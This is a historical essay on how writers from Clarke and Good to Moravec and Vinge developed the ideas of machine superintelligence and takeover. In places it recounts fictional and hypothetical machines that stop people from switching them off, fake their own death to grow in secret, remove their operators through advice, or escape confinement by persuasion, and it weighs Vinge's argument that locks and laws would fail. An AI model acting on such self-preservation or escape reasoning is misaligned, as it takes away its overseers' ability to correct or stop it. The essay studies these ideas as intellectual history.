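*The machines are taking over*, an article on Rosenblatt's perceptron, quoted an expert who said that humans would remain supreme "if they take care". Its author, Young, added a joke that he said computer designers told, in which a weary programmer asks a machine that is always right whether there is a God. Fredric Brown had used the same question in his very short story "Answer" (1954), where the machine replies that there is one now, and a bolt of lightning fuses its switch shut so that nobody can turn it off.

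In October 1967 *Playboy* ran an article dismissing the idea that superintelligent machines would take over the world and squash people with rays. "It's all nonsense, of course", the writer concluded, because a computer only produces numbers on order. The article, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Computers' limitations, as seen in 1967* (2009), suggests that readers already knew the idea, since a magazine has no reason to debunk one they have never heard of.

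Clarke's book also contains a good example of a genuine multiple discovery. In 1960 Yuri Artsutanov, an engineer in Leningrad, proposed a cable from the equator to a satellite to carry cargo into space by electric lift. Four American oceanographers published the same idea in *Science* in 1966 and acknowledged Artsutanov's priority as soon as they heard of it. Jerome Pearson published a third version in 1975. A computer search of the literature had missed the earlier ones, and he was astonished to learn of them from Clarke's testimony to a committee of Congress. Clarke called the space elevator an idea whose time had come. Writers on machine takeover showed no such surprise at finding predecessors, and Clarke could name his from memory.

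### Tracing a borrowed word

Clarke wrote about thinking machines again in *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), which *Playboy* published fourteen months after dismissing the subject. By then Good had published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine and had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Clarke and Kubrick wrote together. The essay reflects what Clarke had learned in the meantime.

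Clarke writes that once machines pass a certain level of intelligence, there will be "a kind of chain reaction", because they will rapidly improve themselves. He predicts "a mental explosion" within a few computer generations, each perhaps lasting only months, and says the merely intelligent machine will give way to the "ultraintelligent machine". He names Good and quotes him several times, so this too is an acknowledged borrowing.

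Clarke repeats Good's claim that the survival of civilisation may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine, and his remark that it "is the last invention that man need make". He leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile, the omission that Barrat complained about decades later. Clarke was writing for a large general readership within about three years of the publication of Good's paper.

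Clarke did print another of Good's warnings, that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire. Good added that people had played with fire before, and that fire had helped keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the "other animals".

He was also more worried about displacement than in 1962. He expected nearly all human labour to become unsaleable, and asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines. He noted that zero was one possible answer, but guessed about a million. He suggested that if the machines regarded a larger population as an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary.

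In *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke* (2001), a message to an internet mailing list, Jim Fehlinger recalled reading the essay in his cousin's copy of *Playboy* more than thirty years earlier. He thought the remark had stuck in his mind because he had wondered whether he would be among the million. He also quoted the ending, in which the machines eventually leave for the rest of the galaxy and people, not at all happy about it, must run their own affairs again.

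Clarke continued to use Good's term. In a piece about life in 2001, published by the California Institute of Technology, he wrote that either contact with intelligent extraterrestrials or the arrival of "ultra-intelligent machines" would make any discussion of the future meaningless. After either of them, he wrote, "all bets are off". He thought the machines would probably arrive by 2001.

The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz's wording shows that he drew on Good. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote: "The survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good's 1965 paper had opened with almost the same sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

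Lukasiewicz must have taken the sentence from Good's paper or from somebody who had quoted it. It repeats both Good's term and his odd opinion, that people need the machine to survive and need it early, in the same order and almost the same words. The individual words are weaker evidence. Anyone writing about the subject will use "machine" and "survival", and "explosion" in the title proves nothing, because by 1974 people spoke of population explosions and information explosions. "Ultraintelligent" is better evidence, since a writer who reached the idea alone could have written "superhuman", "superintelligent" or "cleverer than us". But two people could still put the same common prefix in front of a common adjective.

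In the rest of the sentence, he wrote that the machine might instead "take over" and "render the human race redundant". This points to a later paper, from 1970, in which Good imagined a future where "the machines took over and men became redundant". Both expressions are ordinary English, so the resemblance would be weak evidence if the first half of the sentence had not already established a connection.

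Lukasiewicz then says that a merely intelligent man could hardly expect to predict the effects of an ultraintelligent device, though he finds the temptation irresistible. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists him for making this point nineteen years before Vernor Vinge made it famous. But as Burden notes, Good had already written that the machine would transform society in "an unimaginable way", so Lukasiewicz was stating more plainly a point already in his source. He made the surpassing, control and displacement claims, and the evidence that he knew Good's work is about as strong as it can be without a statement from him that he did.

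A distinctive word can show that an author borrowed an idea, but an author who doesn't use the word may still have borrowed it. Someone who heard the idea in conversation, or read it in translation, would naturally put it in his own words. If Clarke had replaced Good's term with his own and left out Good's name, his 1968 essay might now look like an independent discovery.

### Governments and governing machines

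The best candidate for an outsider is the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote *Summa Technologiae*, a long philosophical book about the future of technology. According to Nautilus' *The Book No One Read*, Lem intended it as a secular counterpart to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*. Lem's book appeared in Poland in 1964 but not in full in English until 2013, so few people who wrote about the subject in English could have learned from it.

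But Lem could learn from them. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* points out that he followed the new literature on cybernetics closely. One of his chapters is about an "intelligence amplifier", a machine that would amplify thinking as an engine amplifies physical strength. The name comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had published a design for such a device in 1956 and belonged to the same London dining club as Turing and Good.

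People who wanted to build the amplifier could not understand something more intelligent than they are, but Lem suggests that they may not need to. They could treat it as a "black box", a device whose inner workings nobody knows, and look only at the outcome. Turing had made a similar suggestion in 1951, when he said that a machine's teacher need not know how it worked.

A black box is hard to check if its results take a long time to appear. Suppose a ministry of agriculture asks the box for a plan, and harvests rise for ten years. In the eleventh year the soil fails everywhere because the plan has been exhausting it. The ministry was right to judge the box by its outcomes, but all the outcomes it could see in the first ten years were good. By the time it has evidence of a mistake, the country already depends on the plan for its food.

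The contents list of the English *Summa Technologiae* shows that Lem took the political danger seriously. "The Morality of Homeostats" (a homeostat is a machine that keeps itself stable) and "The Dangers of Electrocracy" (rule by electronic machines) follow soon after "The Black Box". Lem both claims that machines could surpass humans and raises the question of control. As far as anyone knows, he reached these ideas independently of Good, though both drew on cybernetics.

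C. M. Cade made the political argument more sharply in 1966, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. He wrote that political leaders would slowly realise that people can build machines with superhuman thinking ability. Because building one would take a major national effort, the country that did so would want to use it fully, which would mean letting it make major decisions of national policy. If its owners restricted the information they gave it, it would make poor decisions, but if they did not, they would have virtually surrendered control of the country to it.

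Cade did not think governments could avoid the problem by refusing to build the machine. He argued that any major nation led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, so somebody was bound to try. If the Western countries did not, countries whose people were "more accustomed to iron dictatorships" would. The remaining countries would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to a country that had already done so. He expected this to end in a single authority over the whole earth.

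The argument explains how people could deliberately give up control to machines, even if the machines had no ambition and governments made no mistake about them. In its scenario, two rival governments would both prefer to keep their human ministers, but each believes that a country with a mechanical minister will beat one without. If the other side keeps its ministers, a government can win by replacing its own. If the other side replaces them, the government must do the same to avoid losing. Both therefore hand over control, although neither wanted to.

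Cade's dilemma about information is less convincing. A government could tell the machine everything and still treat its answers as advice. Good's 1970 example, in which a machine removes its opponents through a series of sensible recommendations, suggests that this precaution might not help for long, but Cade did not make that argument. He also left out the possibility of a treaty. Both governments in his example would gain from agreeing not to use such machines, provided that each could check what the other was doing.

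Cade makes the surpassing and control claims without invoking self-improvement. He had no known contact with Good or Wiener. Dubarle had imagined a governing machine in 1948, and Wiener had discussed it in a popular book, so Cade could have come across the general idea in print. However, Dubarle feared what such a machine would do to a country's own citizens, while Cade wrote about competition between countries.

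The same competition appears in *Colossus* (1966), a novel by Dennis Feltham Jones in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers takes control of the planet. Jones's computer improves itself and seizes power, whereas Cade's governments give their power away, although *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes the two writers as making the same argument. In the film version, which Fehlinger quotes, the computer explodes two nuclear missiles in their silos to punish disobedience and then promises to abolish famine, overpopulation and disease. It tells people that they will lose only "the emotion of pride". Turing had also said that people would feel humbled.

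A third work from 1966, *The Tale of the Big Computer* by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, is a fictional history of the world in which computers succeed people. It describes the abolition of war, then a catastrophe in which society ceases to function, and then a "symbiotic age" of people and machines that also ends. A later chapter is called "Computer-Controlled Computer Maintenance". Alfvén's computers evidently no longer need people for repairs, which was why Butler's machines had kept people alive.

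Living through the same events helps explain why three people with no known connection made similar statements in one year, a cluster like those that impressed Ogburn and Thomas. By 1966 both superpowers had nuclear missiles and were using computers to watch for an attack, so it took little imagination to write about a computer that also controlled the missiles. Good had already written in 1962 of an American machine and a Russian one that would hold a summit conference and merge. Chance also accounts for some of the agreement. Clarke reckoned that science-fiction writers had explored the future in tens of thousands of stories, and with that many stories, a few are likely to coincide in any year.

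### Stories that reached the laboratory

In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads from computer to computer learns to improve its own intelligence. It protects itself and gathers resources because doing so helps it reach its goals, and it fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war against humanity and sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance.

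The novel is the more original of the two. Good said in 1970 that a machine might have its operators replaced, but he gave no reason why it would try to stay switched on. Ryan gave one in his novel seven years later, long before Omohundro made the general argument. The film seems to have added no new argument, but far more people saw it than read the novel. A reader who commented on the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* called the film "what most people think of when it comes to AI risk".

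Some AI researchers read these stories too. Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), considered the danger in the 1960s. Clarke's 1968 essay quotes him as saying it is unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". Minsky left open whether people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke found the last phrase ominous and complained that hardly any study of computers and society had faced the question. *Life* magazine attributed more sensational remarks to Minsky in 1970, but the quotation is disputed, so Clarke's essay is safer evidence of his views.

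Minsky set out the danger more fully in 1984, in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. The first of the three risks he described comes from giving a servant a goal and letting it choose the means. The more methods it has to choose from, the more accidents can happen, and people may find out too late that it has misinterpreted what they wanted.

The second risk is self-deception. Minsky thought people were wrong to believe that they know what they want and merely have trouble putting it into words, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous". If he was right, Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine is harder to follow than it sounds. A father who wishes for two hundred pounds knows that he does not want his son to die. But he may not have decided how much freedom he would give up for safety, or how much comfort he would give up for his grandchildren,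 so even careful questioning might not give the machine a settled answer to carry out.

Minsky called the third risk the "ultimate" one. It arises when people design programs that pursue goals and also make themselves steadily more powerful. He wrote that people will be tempted to do this, partly to gain power and partly to save themselves the effort of working out what they want. With such machines, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their own goals ahead of people's. He did not explain how the accident would happen, but he connected Wiener's problem of the badly stated wish with Good's self-improving machine more directly than any of the earlier writers had.

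Minsky acknowledged some of his fictional sources. He cited Faust, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw" for the misunderstood wish, and Williamson's "With Folded Hands", *Colossus*, the computer HAL in *2001* and the villain of Vinge's novella for machines that turn on their makers. He did not credit Wiener in the passage, but he probably had contact with him at the least, because Wiener had used the tales of the apprentice and the paw to make the same point for fifteen years, and the two men were at MIT together until Wiener died in 1964. Minsky also likely had contact with Good, because both advised on *2001* and Clarke quoted them a few paragraphs apart.

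A single film thus connects Clarke, Good and Minsky. Minsky also wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler's main subject was molecular machinery, including machines that could build things atom by atom and copy themselves. He warned that both these replicators and thinking machines threatened human life, and he expected artificial intelligence to speed up engineering enormously. He made the surpassing and displacement claims, and a version of the self-improvement claim in which AI helps to design better technology of every kind. Drafts of the book were circulating in California by 1984 among people who also discussed artificial intelligence, so he was not working in isolation.

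Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of how much information a sequence contains, and Minsky both attended the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where the field of artificial intelligence got its name. In a 1985 paper on the timescale of AI, Solomonoff reached the idea of runaway growth through a different argument from Good's. He thought that within about ten years of building one machine as capable as a person, people could build ten thousand copies of it, which together would match the whole community of computer scientists.

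If those copies work on making computers faster, they speed up their own work, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. Without a physical limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, as in the fastest version of Good's explosion. Solomonoff called the end of that time the "infinity point".

Solomonoff's starting point is easier to accept than Good's. Good assumed a machine that could design something better than itself, which no human engineer has ever had to do. Solomonoff assumed only a machine as good as an engineer and a factory to make more of them, since large teams regularly achieve what none of their members could achieve alone. His argument is weaker where it relies on the size of the team, because ten thousand copies of one mind may have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes, and so could be worth much less than ten thousand different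 people.

Solomonoff worried about the speed of technological change. He listed the major developments of the previous hundred years, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and lasers, and noted that any one of them might take a person years to understand. He then asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. People would have trouble in that case even if every machine followed its instructions, because nobody would have time to decide what to do with the results.

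The mathematician Jack Schwartz, a critic of artificial intelligence, agreed with its enthusiasts in 1987 that if people could create artificial intelligences at all, there was little reason to doubt that "artificial superintelligences" might soon follow. He wrote that these might explore scientific and engineering possibilities far faster than people, or make plans and act on them with "equally overwhelming speed". Because people have had a near-monopoly on higher intelligence throughout their history, he expected the result to be a new economics, sociology and history.

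Schwartz had no stake in making the technology sound powerful. He doubted the first step but considered the later ones plausible if somebody managed it. Samuel, by contrast, had allowed in 1960 that one machine might build a better one but denied that this would give it a will of its own. Schwartz claimed that machines could surpass humans, came close to describing self-improvement, and at least raised the question of control by writing of machines that act on their own plans. In the passage he uses none of Good's distinctive terms and names no predecessor. By 1987, however, the argument had been in print for twenty-eight years and had appeared in *Playboy*, so an American mathematician could easily have absorbed it without remembering where.

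## Moravec and Vinge, 1978 to 1993

When Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge met at a conference in 1982, each had already concluded that machines would soon surpass people. Moravec, a roboticist, had reached this conclusion by estimating how much computing a brain does and how quickly computers were getting cheaper. Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, had reached it after having trouble with a story.

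### How many computers make a brain

In the mid-1970s Moravec was programming a vehicle at Stanford University to steer around obstacles with a television camera. The computer took several minutes to process each picture, so he could wait hours to learn whether a change to the program had helped. He came to think the whole field had this problem. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he argued that AI researchers' computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing. He revised the essay in 1978, and the science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed a version in 1979.

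Moravec thought intelligence was easier to build than people assumed, because evolution had produced it more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Yet in one film an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl for a long time, retreats to its lair, then comes out and pulls the cork. Crows and ravens, whose brains are built differently from those of mammals, often outwit people. Ogburn and Thomas had reasoned similarly that an invention made several times separately probably did not depend on a rare stroke of luck.

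Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on weak hardware, and compared it to early attempts at flight. Even a well-designed aeroplane stays on the ground without enough power for its weight, but with enough power a roof shingle will fly. He made two estimates of the brain's computing power.

Moravec's first estimate is based on eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, and the eye handles about ten images a second. The visual system therefore performs some 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match the visual system. Moravec then reduced the gap to a factor of about 100,000, because a computer need not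 apply every operation to every part of the picture.

Moravec's second estimate is based on the number of states a system could move to next. If there are *N* equally likely states and each step takes *t* seconds, the system's computing power is log₂ *N* / *t* bits per second. Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and that each can change a thousand times a second. This gives 40 trillion bits per second. A PDP-10 could pick one of about 2²⁷ combinations of instruction and storage location every microsecond, or 27 million bits per second, which Moravec corrected to 8.5 million. He called the gap "about a million", though his corrected figure makes it nearly five million.

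This measure counts variety whether or not it is useful. A box of 40 billion electronic coins, each landing heads or tails at random a thousand times a second, would score as high as a brain but could not recognise a face. Moravec partly addressed this problem by assuming that evolution uses neurons efficiently, since wasted neurons still consume energy.

A transistor had cost $100 in 1951 and about a twentieth of a cent in 1976, and Moravec estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors went into washing machines and cars, and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars already bought a thousand machines, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. In ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, roughly the power of one brain. Moravec assumed that software would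 keep pace, because big computers greatly help programmers, and concluded that machines as intelligent as people could begin to appear in about ten years.

Moravec's later dates for hardware that could match the brain were more distant. *Mind Children* (1988) made his case at book length. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cited the book for an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, and said that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another disputed Moravec's assumption that a neuron is a simple switch. They suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the computers short by a factor of ten billion. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted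 that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

An error about the brain's computing power has a limited effect on this kind of forecast. If the gap between computers and the brain had been ten times as large as Moravec thought, it would have closed only five years later at the rate of progress he usually assumed. His assumption about software was riskier, because transistors can get cheaper without anyone learning what program to run on them.

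### Losing by competition

The essay ends with what happens after machines match people. Moravec expected them to be cheaper than people to produce and maintain, to work without tiring, and to live happily in places where people need expensive protection, especially space. Most significantly, he thought, they could work as engineers and programmers on their own hardware and software, making each generation cleverer and cheaper than the last.

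Moravec's version of the self-improvement claim starts earlier and more slowly than Good's. Good's process begins with an ultraintelligent machine, whereas Moravec thought that even the clumsy programs of the near future would help people write better ones, long before any program matched a person. He used the word "explosion" only for the spread of cheap processors.

Moravec expected machines to outcompete humans rather than rebel against them. However benevolent their makers made them, he wrote, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed". He argued that societies, like organisms, evolve, and that those able to expand fastest come to dominate. Communities in space with more machines and fewer people would grow faster, and the people in them would become a "parasitic drag". In the long run, the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

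The ratio of people to machines can approach zero while people flourish. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and the machines double every two years while the people double every twenty. After forty years there are four times as many people as at the start, but about a million times as many machines. People then make up only about four in every million of the combined population, although neither group has harmed the other. Whether people die out depends on whether they and the machines need the same land, metal and sunlight, and on whether the machines leave them any.

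Moravec did not state this last step, but he evidently expected people to disappear. He wrote that a descendant of human culture, but not of human genes, would inherit the universe, and that machines could "reconstitute" living people from stored information if there were a reason to. George Eliot's narrator had also thought that natural selection would favour machines over people. Moravec added an argument about costs, which gives the people who pay for the machines a reason to keep building them.

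The essay therefore contains the surpassing, self-improvement and displacement claims. The control claim is almost missing, because Moravec's machines can do exactly as people ask and still replace them. In *The Universal Robot*, a later paper published by NASA, Moravec expected robots with the abilities of reptiles to act as people's "literal-minded slaves" within about a decade. He presented such machines as a convenience, although Wiener had spent fifteen years warning about them.

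### Moravec's case for going ahead

Moravec predicted that machines would replace people, but wrote that this "may not be as bad as it sounds". He argued that the machines could preserve everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes, and would probably benefit from doing so. He added that people must die in any case and can hope for immortality only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see that culture become as capable as possible.

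He also thought that holding the machines back would be "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". He argued that sooner or later an unstoppable virus would evolve, an asteroid would hit the earth, or invaders would arrive from a culture that had not slowed its own development. The more varied and competent people's descendants were, he thought, the better they would cope with these threats.

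That argument supports having capable descendants eventually, but it gives little reason to have them within ten years. Large asteroids strike at intervals of many millions of years, so taking a century to make the machines safer would add very little to the danger from asteroids. A deadly virus is a better reason to hurry, because one could appear at any time, but machines much less capable than Moravec's might help against it. It also matters who survives. If machines have already replaced people when an asteroid destroys the earth, they may save the culture but not any people.

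Moravec proposed a way for "the egomaniacs among us" to join the machines. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, examines a clump of about a hundred neurons and writes a program that imitates it. The patient holds a button that switches between the real clump and the imitation. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves to the next clump, until a computer is running the patient's whole mind. The patient can then think a thousand times as fast, keep copies in case of accidents, and travel to the moon by radio.

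But Moravec went on to describe people exchanging memories and skills. He thought other people's talents would usually be better than one's own, so the temptation to replace one's own would be overwhelming. He expected individuality to wear away gradually until there was a single "community mind". The patient would escape death and displacement by machines but would eventually stop being a separate person. Moravec called it a "pleasant possibility" that other species, perhaps including dolphins and squid, could join too. He returned to the subject in *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), an essay subtitled "How to Get There From Here and What to do Afterwards".

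### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!" in *Analog* in March 1966. According to Wikipedia, the bookworm is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee given human intelligence and a wireless link by scientists. A reviewer at The Alexandrian compares the link to a search engine in one's brain, stocked with Pentagon, CIA and FBI files.

The reviewer also finds Vinge's later idea of the singularity in the story, while admitting that Vinge had not yet fully developed it. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, though a chimpanzee who can look up anything falls far short of a machine that outthinks everybody. Vinge himself later classified the story under intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend a living mind, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

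The obvious sequel was about the first human to receive such a link. Vinge tried writing something like it, but John W. Campbell, who still edited the magazine, rejected it. Vinge recalled in a later introduction to the story that Campbell's letter began by saying that Vinge could not write this story and neither could anyone else.

Campbell was making a practical point about fiction, not giving a warning, and his letter does not mention machines. A writer can say that a character is far more intelligent than any human, but must also make the character speak and act, using only ideas the writer is able to have. Campbell had faced this difficulty himself in "The Machine", his 1935 story about a machine that improves itself beyond human understanding, in which he made the machine leave the earth. No evidence connects that story to Vinge, although Campbell was now his editor.

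Vinge later turned the problem into a forecast. He argued that superhuman minds would soon exist, and that since nobody could write convincingly about them, nobody could write convincingly about the future after they appeared. In January 1983 he published a column in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage given in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he says that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge wrote that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

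Vinge explained what he meant in *Vernor Vinge*, an interview printed in Lightspeed. He said that Mark Twain, if brought forward to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. Earlier inventions had changed the world in ways that people could still understand, as Twain could, but superhuman intelligence would leave them as unable to understand it as the goldfish.

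The comparison probably exaggerates how little people could know. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster can predict that she will win without being able to predict her next move. Similarly, if people knew what a superhuman mind wanted, they might foresee the result without understanding the method. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest for minds whose aims nobody knows, which are also the minds people have most reason to fear.

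### Four routes and a range of dates

In March 1993 Vinge gave a talk at a symposium that NASA helped sponsor. In the written version, he describes four ways people might create an intelligence greater than their own. They might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network of computers and its users might "wake up" as a single mind. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

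Vinge gives the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but he also observes that the first three depend largely on better hardware. If each of the four routes has an even and independent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is about 94 per cent. If the first three succeed or fail together, it is only 75 per cent. Vinge says that in the case of failure, nothing would ever wake up, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

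Vinge thought the routes through networks and closer connections to computers would probably be easier than building an artificial mind, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped they would be safer, but an amplified human would keep the "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that makes people treat competition as deadly, and the first such people would be a sinister elite. He supposed that a mind built from scratch might even be kinder.

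Vinge says in the essay that he bases his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, for which he cites Moravec's *Mind Children*. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By 2001, when The New York Times profiled him, he thought the most likely period was between 2020 and 2040. As of late 2026, about four years of his original range remain, and no machine yet surpasses people in every area.

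Moravec's and Vinge's dates thus come from the same reading of the hardware trend, so their agreement does not independently confirm that reading. Vinge disagreed with Moravec about software, however. He expected developing it to be tricky, with many false starts, so that intelligent machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

### Why locks and laws would fail

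Vinge argues that once minds greater than human drive progress, they will make still more intelligent minds in less and less time. He compares this to the arrival of human beings. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, which has to test solutions in the world, whereas people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests even faster would outpace people in a similar way. He calls the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

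Drexler shared this worry, but thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. To argue against confinement, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends a minute reading a message, the prisoner has nearly two years to compose the next one. Vinge thinks that a prisoner with some years to work would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

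The argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, but a machine might not. It also assumes that long thought can make up for a shortage of facts. Vinge himself saw a limit to what speed alone could do. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", doubted that it would last more than a few weeks of outside time, and asked whether a dog thinking at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. But he believed that most speculation about superintelligence stopped at this weaker kind, and that a mind different in quality would be harder still to hold. If two years' thinking between messages is enough for a prisoner to escape, the masters have little chance against one who is also cleverer than they are.

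If they ignored the advice, they would have no use for the prisoner, and they would be more tempted to listen each time the advice turned out well. Good's 1970 example of a machine that recommends its own operators works the same way.

Drexler also suggested building rules into the machine, much as Asimov had done in his stories. Vinge replies that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, so people competing with each other would prefer the dangerous version. He thinks laws against building such machines would fail for the same reason. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, the economic, military and artistic advantages of automation would be too great to give up, and a ban would only ensure that "someone else will get them first".

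That conclusion follows if the ban leaves somebody out. Like Cade in 1966, Vinge did not consider a treaty that covered everybody. His four routes partly answer this objection, because a treaty on artificial intelligence would leave the other three open. He thought that people were already increasing human intelligence by improving networks and screens, mostly without realising it. To close those three routes, governments would have to restrict much of ordinary computing and biology.

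Moravec and Vinge both treat competition as irresistible. In Moravec's essay, people lose to machines because people cost more, while in Vinge's, rivalry between people prevents them from stopping the machines.

Vinge's forecast is much darker than Moravec's, at least in places. He thinks the human race could become physically extinct, though this may not be the most frightening outcome. A superhuman mind might still use minds of about human ability as parts of larger systems, and these might be the nearest thing to human beings left. Some might do nothing but process signals, and others might be recognisably human but so single-mindedly devoted to a task that people today would consider them insane.

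Vinge writes that people cannot prevent the singularity but can choose its initial conditions, as someone who sets off an avalanche may choose where to push. He admits that they may not know the right place to push. Even in the kindest future he can imagine, people who live for thousands of years must keep growing mentally or become like a repeating tape loop, and a mind that has grown enough may feel little kinship with the person it once was. Moravec had accepted the loss of individuality in exchange for better communication, but Vinge sees it as a reason to doubt that "good" and "evil" would still apply. Despite his optimism, he writes that he would sometimes prefer to be looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

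Vinge's essay makes all four claims and gives reasons for each. It also passes Patinkin's test of the central message, since its subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era" and Vinge devotes much of the text to possible ways to survive.

### What Vinge knew in 1983 and what he found by 1993

Vinge credits earlier writers generously in his 1993 paper. He quotes Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark about a singularity, notes that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, and then quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. He cites Moravec on the hardware trend and Drexler on the threat and on confinement. He offers four works as evidence that people came to recognise the danger between the 1960s and the 1980s: Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), and his own "Bookworm, Run!" and *Omni* column. He cites a 1962 Poul Anderson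 story, four years earlier than his own, for the direct connection of brains to computers. He does not mention Turing, Wiener or Butler.

After quoting Good's 1965 paragraph, Vinge says that Good understood the runaway but did not pursue "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argues that such a machine would no more be people's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The criticism is fair to the 1965 paragraph but overlooks papers, apparently unknown to Vinge, in which Good wrote of human extermination (1958) and of machines removing their operators (1970). The comparison also leaves out that people will design at least the first such machine, whereas rabbits did not design people.

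A list of sources from 1993 is weak evidence of what Vinge knew ten years earlier. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, he said he had looked for precursors when NASA asked him for the talk. He gave Ulam's memoir of von Neumann as an example, so he may well have found it only then.

Vinge probably arrived at the word "singularity" independently of von Neumann, though this is a small rediscovery because it concerns only a word. He told Lightspeed that it probably occurred to him while he was speaking on a panel in 1982, because very little information can get out of a black hole. His 1983 column also compares the future to a black hole. Ulam's memoir doesn't mention black holes, and Vinge uses the word for a different cause, the creation of minds greater than human. He had been using it for about ten years when he quoted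 von Neumann in 1993.

Vinge's debt to Good probably predates the column. In the 1993 essay he discusses Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which asks people to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He could not find where Good had published it and asked readers for help, but he clearly remembered hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. Someone who had heard of the rule could easily have heard of Good's intelligence explosion too, perhaps from Clarke's essay in *Playboy*. The period before 1983 therefore counts as probable contact, and the 1993 essay as declared borrowing.

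Vinge has never claimed credit for much more than the word "singularity". In the *Locus* interview he spoke of ideas that "others had been talking about earlier". He told *Lightspeed* that the idea of superhuman artificial intelligence went back at least to the 1950s, and that the idea of something beyond understanding was probably "lurking out there too". *The New York Times* also described him as humble about claiming the idea.

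### The meeting of 1982

The panel was part of an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In a 2008 interview published as Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled first meeting Moravec there. Vinge said that Moravec "already knew all this" and agreed with everything except the term. Moravec told him that the change would be unintelligible only to those it left behind, and that he himself intended "to ride that curve". Vinge told Lightspeed the same story in 2012, but did not name his friend in robotics.

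Moravec and Vinge probably did not share the panel. Vinge said the other speakers were Marvin Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan, and he did not include Moravec in either interview. Minsky's presence links Vinge to the people around Good two years before Minsky wrote the afterword to *True Names*.

Moravec and Vinge are not known to have had any contact before 1982. Vinge's story had appeared in 1966 and Moravec's essay in 1979, so each had reached his conclusion before the 1982 meeting. But both had published in *Analog*, and either could have read the other there. After the meeting, they certainly knew of each other's work. Vinge cited *Mind Children* in 1993, and Moravec put a copy of Vinge's essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), on his web pages at Carnegie Mellon.

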